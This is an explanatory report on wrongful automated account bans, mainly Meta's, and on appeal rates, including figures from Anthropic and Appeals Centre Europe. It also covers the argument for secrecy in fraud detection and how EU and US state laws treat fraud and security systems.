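The dispute over Meta's bans is larger, and it is harder to settle because Meta has admitted much less. TechCentral.ie's *Instagram users complain of massive bans* (2025) reported that complaints about sudden Instagram bans multiplied in early June 2025. Within months, tens of thousands of people were complaining of wrongful bans on Instagram and Facebook, and more than 500 of them contacted the BBC. Many said Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*.

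Some banned users lost their livelihoods for a time. Yassmine Boussihmed, who had spent five years building an Instagram profile for her dress shop in Eindhoven, lost clients when Meta banned her. Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary, told CTV News that he had heard nothing about his appeal after about 130 days, which included his busiest season. Meta had cited its rules on child sexual exploitation, although he said his last post was about DJing. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, was cut off for 12 days from the private Facebook groups where he and other patients exchange advice.

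Meta acknowledged that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups in June 2025 but denied a wider problem. It said incorrect account suspensions had not increased and the number of complaints did not indicate over-enforcement, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?*. Meta's Korean office instead described a global crackdown on child sexual content, in an explanation posted by Minhee Choi, a South Korean legislator (BGR's *If You Were Banned From Instagram, AI Might Be To Blame*). In July, Meta announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. A lower threshold for removing accounts would be consistent with both the announcement and the complaints, but Meta has not confirmed that it made this change. If 3 per cent of those removals were mistakes, about 19,000 accounts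 would have been removed on a false accusation.

Meta frequently reversed bans when the BBC asked about them, which is the best evidence that some bans were wrong. A woman in Texas got her account back, without an explanation, about seven hours after the BBC enquired. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't establish what share of all bans were wrong, but they show that a second review could find errors that the normal appeal had missed.

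Human review did not always prevent mistaken bans. The BBC understood that a moderator had double-checked the case of Ryan, a former teacher in London, and agreed that he had broken the child exploitation rules. Meta restored his account at the end of July 2025 and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his experience. Two days later it restored his Facebook account but not his Instagram account. Ryan is a pseudonym, used because a public link to such an accusation could do further damage even if the accusation is false.

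### Owners banned for what a hijacker posted

Platforms sometimes ban people whose accounts have been hacked. Athenia Rodney has run JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. Several people who sent comments to the Oversight Board also said that Meta had disabled their accounts after strangers broke into them.

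In such a case, the system may correctly detect that illegal material was posted from the account, but it is a mistake to assume that the owner posted it. Proving her identity did not help Rodney, perhaps because nobody doubted that she owned the account. The relevant question was who had been logged in when the material appeared.

Meta often has evidence of whether an account was hijacked. *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, March 2026) gives an example of an AI system that stopped a hijacking because it detected a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. The same three signs could prompt a check before a permanent ban. Meta could hide an illegal post and lock the account immediately, then find out whether the owner was in control. A real offender might fake a hijacking, so the signs should lead to an investigation and not automatically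 clear the owner.

### The move to newer AI

In the March announcement, Meta also said that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies that employ human reviewers. It would introduce each system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods. Meta said people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

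By June, Meta had replaced people with language models for about half of review requests, and it aimed to automate at least 90 per cent in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). The headline of *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents the target as a share of staff, but it was a share of review requests in some categories.

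A New York Times investigation published in July included the case of Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. It never identified the post at fault, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. A week after she appealed, Meta told her it would permanently delete all her information and that she could not request another review.

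Meta replied that its new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. It added that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper raised. Those older tools were also AI, according to 凤凰网's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese account of the investigation. Meta can therefore fairly object to anyone who blames the language models for those five bans. But it compared its new tools with people rather than with the older tools, so its reply doesn't show whether the new tools would have spared Hanson or Rodney.

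The percentages are also hard to interpret. Harrison Dupré reported that Meta told the Guardian they were averages from its latest tests of enforcement against violating content. Meta did not give the starting error rate. If 10 of every 100 removals by people were mistakes, 8.7 of every 100 by the new tools would be. The total number of mistakes would still rise if the new tools removed over 15 per cent more posts than people did, because 0.87 × 1.15 is about 1.

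The average of 13 per cent, like Meta's precision figures, may hide differences between types of harm. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, Meta's new systems found twice as much violating content as its review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60 per cent. If the later average measures the same thing, the improvement in some other categories must have been much smaller, or negative. Meta did not publish separate results for child exploitation, where one error can get someone's account banned. These tests, too, cover posts rather than bans, and don't measure how often appeals correct mistakes.

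Appeals appear to have become harder. Employees told the Guardian that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and that users now had more trouble getting mistakes fixed. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian press reports. A person could have reviewed her case that quickly, but not in much depth. Meta has promised that people will play "a key role", but they could do so by designing and supervising the appeal system without reading each appeal.

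Fast human review is possible for a few accounts. In October 2026, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally, after President Lula's campaign accused the company of limiting his reach. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. Its filing listed, among other measures, human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

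Restoring a suspended account does not make up for the time lost, so even a two-hour suspension can be too long. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. A Meta executive first attributed the suspension to unusually high activity. The next day he said that Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, an AI model, reading profiles and posts. Heavy posting and automated reading are reasonable warning signs of abuse, but a large protest also leads to heavy posting, and its organisers may have good reasons to read profiles and posts automatically.

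### When a platform reports its user

A wrongful ban does the most damage when the company also reports the user to the authorities. After Discord's staff confirm that a user tried to share illegal imagery, the company removes the image, bans the user and sends a report to NCMEC, which works with law enforcement. By that account, Discord should not have reported the 8,400 users in the 2026 incident, because the employees who reviewed their images cleared them. Discord does not say in its statement whether it reported them.

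Meta says that Facebook, Instagram and Threads made over 2.6 million such reports in the last quarter of 2025, or about 28,000 a day. Over 2 million concerned photos and videos that people had shared or re-shared. More than 660,000 concerned inappropriate contact with children, such as an adult asking a minor for sexual images, and some of those involved a child in apparent immediate danger. One video shared by 1,000 people could lead to 1,000 reports, so the total doesn't measure the number of abusers or abused children.

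The strength of a report depends partly on how the platform found the material. A close match with a known illegal image is strong evidence about the picture, because a person has already examined the original. A classifier's flag on a new picture gives only a probability that it is illegal. A parent might photograph a child's rash for a doctor, and the picture could look illegal to both software and a stranger. A reviewer who sees only the image can't know who took it or why. Police can find out, but by then the parent is under investigation for child abuse.

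If 1 per cent of Meta's 2 million reports about images over three months were mistaken, that would be 20,000 reports. The true rate could be higher or lower, and it cannot be calculated from Meta's count of reports. Measuring it would require following a random sample of reports to the end of the police inquiry and separating innocent pictures from cases that police dropped for lack of evidence.

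Users flagged by a false match may spend months not knowing whether police are involved. Ryan told the BBC that he feared officers would "knock on the door". No one in the BBC's article describes an actual visit, so the article is evidence of distress but not of wrongful investigations.

An operator can't hold every report until it is certain, because a child may be in danger in the meantime. But it can state in the report whether an employee has viewed the image, whether the match was exact, and whether the account showed signs of hijacking. It can also send a correction when it reverses a ban. Restoring the account does not withdraw the report, and police who hear nothing further may keep investigating someone the platform has cleared.

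## Notice, explanation and appeal

Many people who lose an account never learn what they supposedly did wrong. Operators have a serious reason to say little, because a thief or a spammer can use the same explanation to avoid detection next time.

### The case for secrecy

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned this worry into a game. Pupils from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school might use the number of books to decide whom to admit. But once parents knew this, they could fill an attic with unread books. In the game, a player called Jury publishes a rule, f, for accepting or rejecting people. A second player, Contestant, can then change the facts that the rule looks at, from x to y, at a cost of c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so cheating gains Contestant 2:

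change x to y when f(x) = −1, f(y) = 1 and c(x, y) < 2

Suppose an online marketplace lets people sell gift cards only from accounts above a minimum age. Fraudsters' accounts are at most 20 days old, and honest sellers' accounts are at least 35 days old. A secret minimum of 30 days separates the two groups perfectly. Now suppose the marketplace publishes the rule. An accepted account earns a fraudster $25, and each extra day of age costs $1, whether the fraudster waits or buys an older account. A fraudster with a 20-day-old account will pay $10 to reach the minimum, so the rule no longer separates the two groups.

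*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes the same contest from a legal point of view. An operator can't observe honesty, so it relies on proxies such as the age of an account, and people can change a proxy without becoming more honest. The operator can respond by disclosing less, collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it often, or switching to facts that people can't easily alter.

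The drawbacks of these alternatives make the case for secrecy strong. Collecting more data means more surveillance of everyone, and a score based on facts people can't change gives an honest person no way to improve it. Some honest users might prefer a secret rule to either.

### Where the argument weakens

A published rule can still work if the operator plans for evasion. If the marketplace raises its published minimum to 45 days, even a fraudster with a 20-day-old account would have to spend $25 to gain $25, so cheating is no longer profitable. An honest seller with a 35-day-old account has to wait 10 more days because the rule is public, but the marketplace makes no wrong decisions.

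Hardt's team tested this approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Some changes make spam much less useful to the spammer. A message meant to spread malware, for instance, doesn't work without its link. The team's classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed the system only a little. The researchers accept that some classifiers may need secrecy, but they call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its results. A fraudster with accounts of many different ages could find a fixed minimum account age between 1 and 100 days in seven tests, by halving the range each time, while an honest seller usually has one account and can't experiment.

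Secrecy can even increase an operator's errors. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as follows:

price of opacity = error rate when people guess the rule − error rate when they know it

If the marketplace keeps its 45-day minimum secret and sellers believe it is still 30, honest sellers with 35-day-old accounts won't wait, and the marketplace will refuse them. Fraudsters who pay to reach 30 days will also fail, but they would have failed under the published rule too, so secrecy adds errors only against honest sellers. In the team's experiments with loan data, secrecy did the most harm to people with few acquaintances to learn from. In other cases, secrecy can help.

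In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model people who can't see an operator's current rule and respond instead to a weighted average of its past rules. In some settings, hiding the rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember old rules. At γ = 0.9, the worst case is 10 times as many mistakes. The model assumes that the operator learns after each decision whether it was correct, but a company that blocks payments usually doesn't find out.

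### Four things an operator could disclose

The strongest reply to the secrecy argument is that disclosure can be partial. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that people can exploit a disclosure only if it teaches them a change that they can make, that is worth making, and that leads to a wrong decision. Many disclosures do not meet all three conditions. Their examples come largely from areas such as credit and parole, where most people have only one identity. A spammer with a thousand disposable accounts can exploit much more, but still gains little from some kinds of information.

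| What the operator discloses | Value to somebody evading detection | Value to somebody wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| That it acted | Low, since a test from another account often reveals it | High, since nobody can contest an unknown decision |
| Which rule it applied | Low, if the rules are already public | High, since it identifies the accusation |
| Which post, payment or login triggered it | Moderate, since it shows which attempt failed | High, since the person can add context or report a hijacking |
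| Which signals, weights and thresholds it used | High | Usually low, though an auditor may need them |

The first row has exceptions. Banks must not reveal reports of suspected money laundering, and a platform that hides a spammer's posts without notice may delay the spammer's move to a new account. That delay lasts only until the spammer looks for the posts from another account, but a user whose posts are hidden by mistake may keep posting for months without knowing that nobody can see them.

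The third row is the hardest because somebody who uploads 100 illegal images and learns which one matched also learns something about what the database contains. An operator could reasonably withhold the item then and still name the rule. For most other bans, the user already has the post, and pointing to it reveals little about the detection method. A payment company could likewise tell a buyer which firm refused the payment without listing the signals behind the refusal, so the buyer at least knows whom to call.

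Operators can also disclose some parts of a system and keep others secret. Cofone and Strandburg quote a 2014 paper on Reddit, the discussion site, which at the time published its code except for the part that protected votes from automated accounts. They add that a company may cite the risk of people gaming its system to hide bias or poor design, so regulators should ask which disclosure would help a criminal, and how.

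### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a ban

In June 2026, the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent ban. It upheld Meta's removal of an Instagram account that had posted a journalist's face under a bullseye, but found serious faults in how Meta treats banned users and the targets of threats.

Meta did not promptly review either of the two threats. When the journalist's contacts first raised her complaint, the company removed only a post that insulted her. Many users were accusing Meta of banning innocent people, but it had also left up what the Board considered credible threats to shoot someone. The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the account's owner, because earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

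The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Most came from users who said they didn't understand why Meta had banned them or believed the reason was wrong. Many said they had no way to appeal. The number of comments doesn't show how often Meta is wrong, but some comments identify specific faults that Meta could check. In the selection the Board published, one user wrote that Meta had withdrawn a false child exploitation flag and restored their Facebook account, but had left the linked Instagram account disabled with no option to appeal. Another wrote that they had lost an Instagram account of more than 15 years over copyright complaints, and that it stayed closed after the copyright holder withdrew the complaints.

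Under the Board's principles for Meta and other platforms, companies should tell users promptly which rule they broke, what the penalty is and how to appeal, and should explain what part automation played. Banned users should still be able to see the reasons after they lose access, and should be able to argue their case in writing. Companies should prioritize human review in borderline cases. The Board also wants companies to publish the number of accounts they disable, separating bans for a single violation from those that follow repeated strikes. Meta could do all of this without revealing its detection signals.

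The principles are guidance, because the Board treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations. Meta itself referred the case, and the Board still cannot hear appeals from banned users.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) already makes several of these principles legal duties. It covers online services that host or share users' content, so it doesn't apply to declined card payments or closed bank accounts. It does apply to some AI products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) for the parts of its service the law covers.

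A service that removes content or suspends an account must first give the user a *statement of reasons* covering the facts, the rule and any use of automation. The statement must also clearly explain how to seek redress, as SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights group that commented on the Board's case, points out. The law does not require a statement for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. Lawmakers thus accepted the secrecy argument for spammers, but an honest sender mistaken for a spammer may also lose the explanation.

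A platform must run an internal complaint process and may not rely on automation alone to decide complaints. A user who is dissatisfied with the outcome can take the dispute to a certified outside body. The platform must deal with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

One such body is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, it started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. Users submit disputes for free, and the Centre asks the platform for the content, according to the Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). Staff then judge whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights.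 If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. Decisions took 65 days on average.

The Centre doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. The Oversight Board received complaints from people banned for what a hijacker posted and from people falsely accused over images of children. Both groups may therefore have to find another body to hear their disputes.

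### How often appeals succeed

Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal processes, and the platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, according to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). The total includes post removals, visibility restrictions and account suspensions, so it doesn't show how often users succeed in appealing a suspension.

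Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. It ruled against the platform in 88 per cent of them, but most of those rulings were defaults. In 7,378 cases, or 72 per cent of the total, the platform didn't supply the content and nobody examined whether its decision was right. Staff saw the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of them.

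Even the 59 per cent says little about people whom platforms wrongly punished, because most of the reviewed cases were complaints about harmful posts that platforms had refused to remove:

| What the platform did | Cases reviewed with the content | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Left a reported post up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |

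The last row is small because platforms rarely cooperated. Users sent more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and over 5,000 were within the Centre's scope. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible Facebook and Instagram cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. When a user wins by default, the platform can ignore the decision, and there is no finding that could clear the user's name.

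Defaults also distorted earlier headline figures. The Centre's first report showed that it ruled for users in more than three-quarters of about 1,500 decisions, but RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, noted that around two-thirds of those rulings were defaults. At User Rights, another dispute body, 84.4 per cent of concluded proceedings went against the platform, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

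Among AI companies, Anthropic publishes counts of bans, appeals and reversals. The latest counts are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and older ones are in earlier editions, including *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
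| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic publishes the figures without explanation, but more abuse, stricter detection or more generous reviewers could each have contributed. The 2026 page also lists more grounds for a ban than the August 2025 page, including breaches of Anthropic's rules on supported regions, so the periods may not be fully comparable. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost accounts, cites the 3.3 per cent reversal rate from late 2025 as evidence of the scale of the problem. A low reversal rate could equally mean that the bans were accurate or that the appeals were poor.

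### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A reversal rate covers only people who appealed, whereas an error rate covers everybody the operator acted against:

- reversal rate = appeals that succeed ÷ all appeals
- share of bans that are wrong = wrong bans ÷ all bans

A platform can reverse a smaller share of appeals than another and still restore more wrongly banned users. In a hypothetical case, two platforms each ban 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of them wrongly, and decide every appeal correctly. The first hides its appeal form, and only 10 per cent of innocent users and 1 per cent of guilty users find it. It receives 500 appeals from innocent users and 950 from guilty ones, so its reversal rate is 34 per cent. The second puts an appeal button in the ban notice, and half of each group press it. It receives 50,000 appeals and reverses 5 per cent of them, which restores 2,500 innocent users,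 compared with 500 on the first platform.

Reviewers' mistakes also distort the reversal rate. A platform that rejects every appeal has a rate of zero, no matter how many of its bans are wrong.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If every reversal was right, at least 42,000 bans were wrong, equal to about 0.4 per cent of accounts banned in that period. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, the number would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because somebody who runs thousands of automated accounts has little reason to appeal for each one. But innocent people also give up, and reviewers may reject good appeals, so the published counts aren't enough to work out where in this range the true number lies. As with bank closures, reviewing a random sample of bans would narrow the range.

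### What a working appeal needs

People who have lost access to their account need a way to appeal that doesn't require logging in. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells banned users to log in and fill out a form, and says many of them can export their data without asking. This works for a ban because banned users can still log in, but it wouldn't help someone locked out by a hijacker.

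The person then needs enough detail to respond. Someone told only "You broke our rules on fraud" can do little but deny it, but if the notice links to the post, they can explain that it was a warning about a scam. The process should accept new evidence, even after a first refusal. The user whose copyright complaints had been withdrawn, for example, had evidence that should reopen a case.

Somebody other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal, as the Oversight Board recommended in an October 2025 case that SMEX cites. A new reviewer helps most when they can see more than the first one did, such as the login history in a suspected hijacking. They also need the power to reverse everything that followed from the mistake, including strikes, entries on shared lists and action against linked accounts. Somebody also has to check that the reversal has taken effect. In 2026, Discord's reviewers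 cleared thousands of users, but a bug kept the bans in place.

The time limit should depend on what the person loses while waiting. An average of 65 days may be tolerable for a holiday photograph, but not for an account somebody relies on to earn their rent. If a case will take long, the operator can narrow the restriction in the meantime, for example by blocking new posts but leaving messages and records available.

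### Appeals decided by AI

An AI system can read an appeal in seconds, in many languages, at any hour. For a person with a simple case, a quick automated reversal is better than a careful human reversal two months later. But the Oversight Board warned that an appeal is ineffective if it puts the same decision through the same automated process. If the inputs and the model haven't changed, the system will usually repeat its mistake.

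A different model with new information can do better. Suppose 10,000 banned users appeal, 1,000 of them innocent, and the second model restores 80 per cent of the innocent users and 10 per cent of the guilty ones. It restores 800 innocent users within minutes, but it also restores 900 guilty ones, who make up more than half of the total restored. That may be acceptable if the bans were for spam, but not if they were for threats of violence.

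The model also rejects 8,300 appeals, including those of the 200 remaining innocent users. If people checked every rejection, they would find one mistake in about 41 cases, and reviewers who almost always agree with a computer tend to stop looking closely. The operator could instead send reviewers the most serious accusations and the cases with new evidence, plus a random sample of the rest to measure how many rejections are wrong.

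The DSA's ban on fully automated complaint decisions is a useful minimum, but a platform might technically comply by having an employee approve hundreds of the model's refusals an hour. Human review can also fail, as it reportedly did when a moderator confirmed Meta's ban of the London teacher whose account the company later restored. As with bank alerts, a human check is worth little unless the reviewer has new information and can safely disagree.

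Automated appeals also bring back the problem of gaming that Hardt's model describes. A spammer can now use a language model to write thousands of moving explanations with little effort. An AI reviewer that gives much weight to such text will restore the accounts with the most persuasive appeals, which are not necessarily the innocent ones. It should rely more on evidence that is hard to fake, such as years of ordinary use from the same devices. New users have no such history, so their appeals should get priority for human review.

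## What the law exempts and what it requires

Whether a person has a right to reasons or an appeal depends on what they lost and why the operator took it away. Recent AI laws leave out many security systems because of their purpose, such as detecting fraud, and others because what the person loses, such as an email account, isn't on the list of protected services. Older data protection and credit reporting laws cover some of the same decisions, whether or not the software counts as AI.

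### Europe's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as *high-risk*. Companies that make these systems must manage risks, check the data they use, test accuracy, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use these systems to make decisions about people must tell those people. Anyone who receives a serious adverse decision can ask for an explanation.

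The EU AI Act's Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Recital 58, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, is narrower and refers to fraud detection systems "provided for by Union law". A fraud model that a bank builds on its own initiative might therefore fit the exception in the annex but not the one in the recital. The annex is binding, and courts use recitals only to interpret it.

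The exception matters mainly for tools that check loan applications, for example by looking for forged payslips. A model that declines card payments or freezes accounts doesn't assess anyone's ability to repay a loan, so it would fall outside point 5(b) even without the exception.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), the exception would apply only to systems whose main intended use is fraud detection. Such a system would stay outside the high-risk category even if a lender also used its output to judge creditworthiness.

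This could leave a gap. Suppose a man who has just moved house and changed his phone number applies for a loan. A fraud tool gives him a score of 70 out of 100 because both details are new, and the lender treats the score as a reason to refuse him. The fraud tool is not high-risk under the draft, but a credit model that reached the same result from the same two facts would be high-risk, and he could ask for an explanation.

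Systems that look for money laundering don't fall under the exception, because the Commission does not regard laundering as financial fraud and other EU laws govern it. They are still not high-risk unless the bank also uses them to assess creditworthiness, which is the only use point 5(b) covers. A customer whose bank closes an account over suspected laundering therefore gains no rights under the high-risk rules, even though the draft counts bank accounts and payment services as essential private services.

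Point 5(c), which covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, has no exception for fraud detection. But according to the draft, tools that check whether a health insurance claim is valid fall outside point 5(c).

The annex does not list email or social media accounts, and the Commission treats the list as exhaustive. The Commission can add a use only within one of the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. One of those areas covers essential private services, and Recital 58 gives housing, electricity and telecommunications as examples. There is a reasonable case for adding email accounts, since many people need one to deal with their bank, their employer and the government.

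The guidelines are a draft that the Commission issued for comment. The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, moved the date for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027.

### Benefit claims get more protection than bank accounts

Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential benefits, and it has no exception for fraud detection. The Commission's draft gives the example of a tool that flags possible fraud in applications for sickness benefits and passes the flagged applications to a human case handler. The tool is high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

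An agency can't escape the rules by having a case handler approve each decision, because the European Commission looks at what the system is for, not who makes the final decision. This would have mattered in the British Child Benefit case if it had happened in the EU, because HMRC's defence was that its staff made each decision.

The AI Act covers only software that counts as AI, which excludes programs that simply carry out rules written by people. Michigan's MiDAS followed fixed rules, so a European agency that used a similar program might avoid the Act entirely, though the harm to claimants would be just as great. If the agency replaced that program with a more accurate statistical model, it would take on new legal duties, even though it might falsely accuse fewer claimants.

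Even for high-risk benefit systems, the Act relies largely on the maker's own assessment of whether the system complies. Regulators can inspect a system, but for most uses in Annex III the Act does not require an independent audit before the system goes into service.

### How wide should the exemption be?

The Electronic Money Association, which represents payment companies, wanted a wider exemption. In its *EMA response to European Commission consultation on high-risk AI systems* (2025), it asked the Commission to include money-laundering checks and broader fraud compliance. It argued that these systems exist to prevent harm, and that the Act should concentrate on systems that pose a direct and significant risk to people's rights. It also said that many firms buy their tools from large technology companies that refuse to share the technical documents the firms would need to comply.

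Operators can also argue that criminals change their methods quickly. A payment company that discovers a new kind of fraud on a Friday night may need to change its model within hours, and requiring new paperwork for every change could leave customers exposed over the weekend.

The main argument against a wide exemption is that a good purpose doesn't reduce the harm of a mistake. Losing a bank account does the same damage whether the bank suspected fraud or doubted the customer's finances. If anything, the person suspected of fraud needs more protection, because other companies may learn of the suspicion. An exemption based on purpose also gives companies a reason to describe a system as fraud detection when they also use it for other things.

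The industry's arguments support some exemptions better than others. Telling suspects which signals raised their scores can help criminals, but testing the model's accuracy, keeping records and showing them to a regulator does not. A law could exempt fraud systems from detailed explanations and still require operators to measure how often the systems flag innocent people. It could also let operators document urgent changes after making them. Operators do have difficulty with suppliers, but that is a reason to put more duties on suppliers, since a bank that can't find out how its fraud tool works can't tell when the tool is wrong.

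### Colorado drops a condition

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI in consequential decisions, then replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) exempted cybersecurity tools, spam filters and anti-fraud technology that did not use facial recognition, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions included providing or denying a financial service, a job or housing.

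This exemption was circular because the law applied only to systems that made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in them, and an anti-fraud tool that did either lost the exemption. On this wording alone, the law would have covered a fraud model that closed bank accounts. But *SB 189*, Rice's comparison of the two laws, notes that the 2024 law also exempted activities that prevent fraud and other illegal conduct. Banks could have relied on that exemption instead.

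The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) no longer attaches the condition to security systems. It excludes spam filters, firewalls and anti-virus software from its definition of automated decision-making technology. It also excludes from its definition of a consequential decision:

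- content moderation
- activities relating to technologies used for cybersecurity, spam filtering and money-laundering controls
- activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, including identity verification.

Several neighbouring exclusions have a condition. For example, routine business processes are excluded only if they do not materially influence whether somebody gets a service. The legislators therefore knew how to write such a limit, but they did not include one for fraud and security.

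The exclusion for fraud prevention is still not entirely clear. It ends by mentioning controls "required under state or federal law", and that phrase could qualify the whole clause or only its last few words. *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, says the exclusions apply to the extent that systems are performing those compliance functions. On that reading, the law would still cover a bank that used a fraud score to set the price of a loan. Another clause lets companies withhold information that would compromise legally required fraud prevention programmes. That clause would have little purpose if the law never applied to decisions involving such programmes.

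### What a Colorado customer would receive

Where the law does apply, the operator must give notice that it uses automated technology. If the decision goes against the person, the operator has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can correct false data, including the facts used to calculate a score, but can't demand that the score itself be corrected. They can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to change the decision and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the system.

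Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) counts deposit and checking accounts as financial services, and one of its sample notices reads "Bank ABC closed your checking account." Operators would have to give specific reasons, and citing internal policies would not be enough. They would also have to disclose a risk score if it was a principal reason for the decision. The draft gives the example of a tenant who scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage.

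Two customers of the same bank could therefore have different rights. If a model recommends closing an account because of repeated overdrafts, the customer should get a notice, reasons and a chance of human review. If a model recommends closing it because of suspected fraud, the exclusion probably applies and the customer may get none of these. A customer who hears nothing can't tell whether the bank relied on the exclusion or broke the law.

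Businesses nevertheless worry that the rules will cover fraud scores. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to a revised draft from October that would let people request the final score or prediction about them. Crenshaw argued that this would include the output of fraud models and help criminals work out how the models operate. As with other disclosures, the risk comes mainly from people with many accounts, who could compare their scores.

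Crenshaw also criticised the October draft's test for whether a system influenced a decision. The draft presumes influence if a reviewer saw the output and the final decision agreed with it, although the operator can present evidence to the contrary. A good reviewer will often agree with an accurate system, so agreement alone doesn't prove influence.

Operators could directly measure how much a risk score influences their reviewers. Suppose a bank's reviewers close 90 of every 100 flagged accounts when they can see the score, but only 60 of every 100 in a random sample where the bank hides it. Seeing the score then leads to 30 more closures per 100 flagged accounts. If the two rates were the same, the bank would have good evidence that its reviewers reach their own conclusions.

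Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, told the Department of Law in October that many of the rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people who are harmed will depend on that office. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

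### California looks for a human

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Unlike Colorado's law, they do not cover insurance or public benefits. Neither state protects access to an email or social media account as such.

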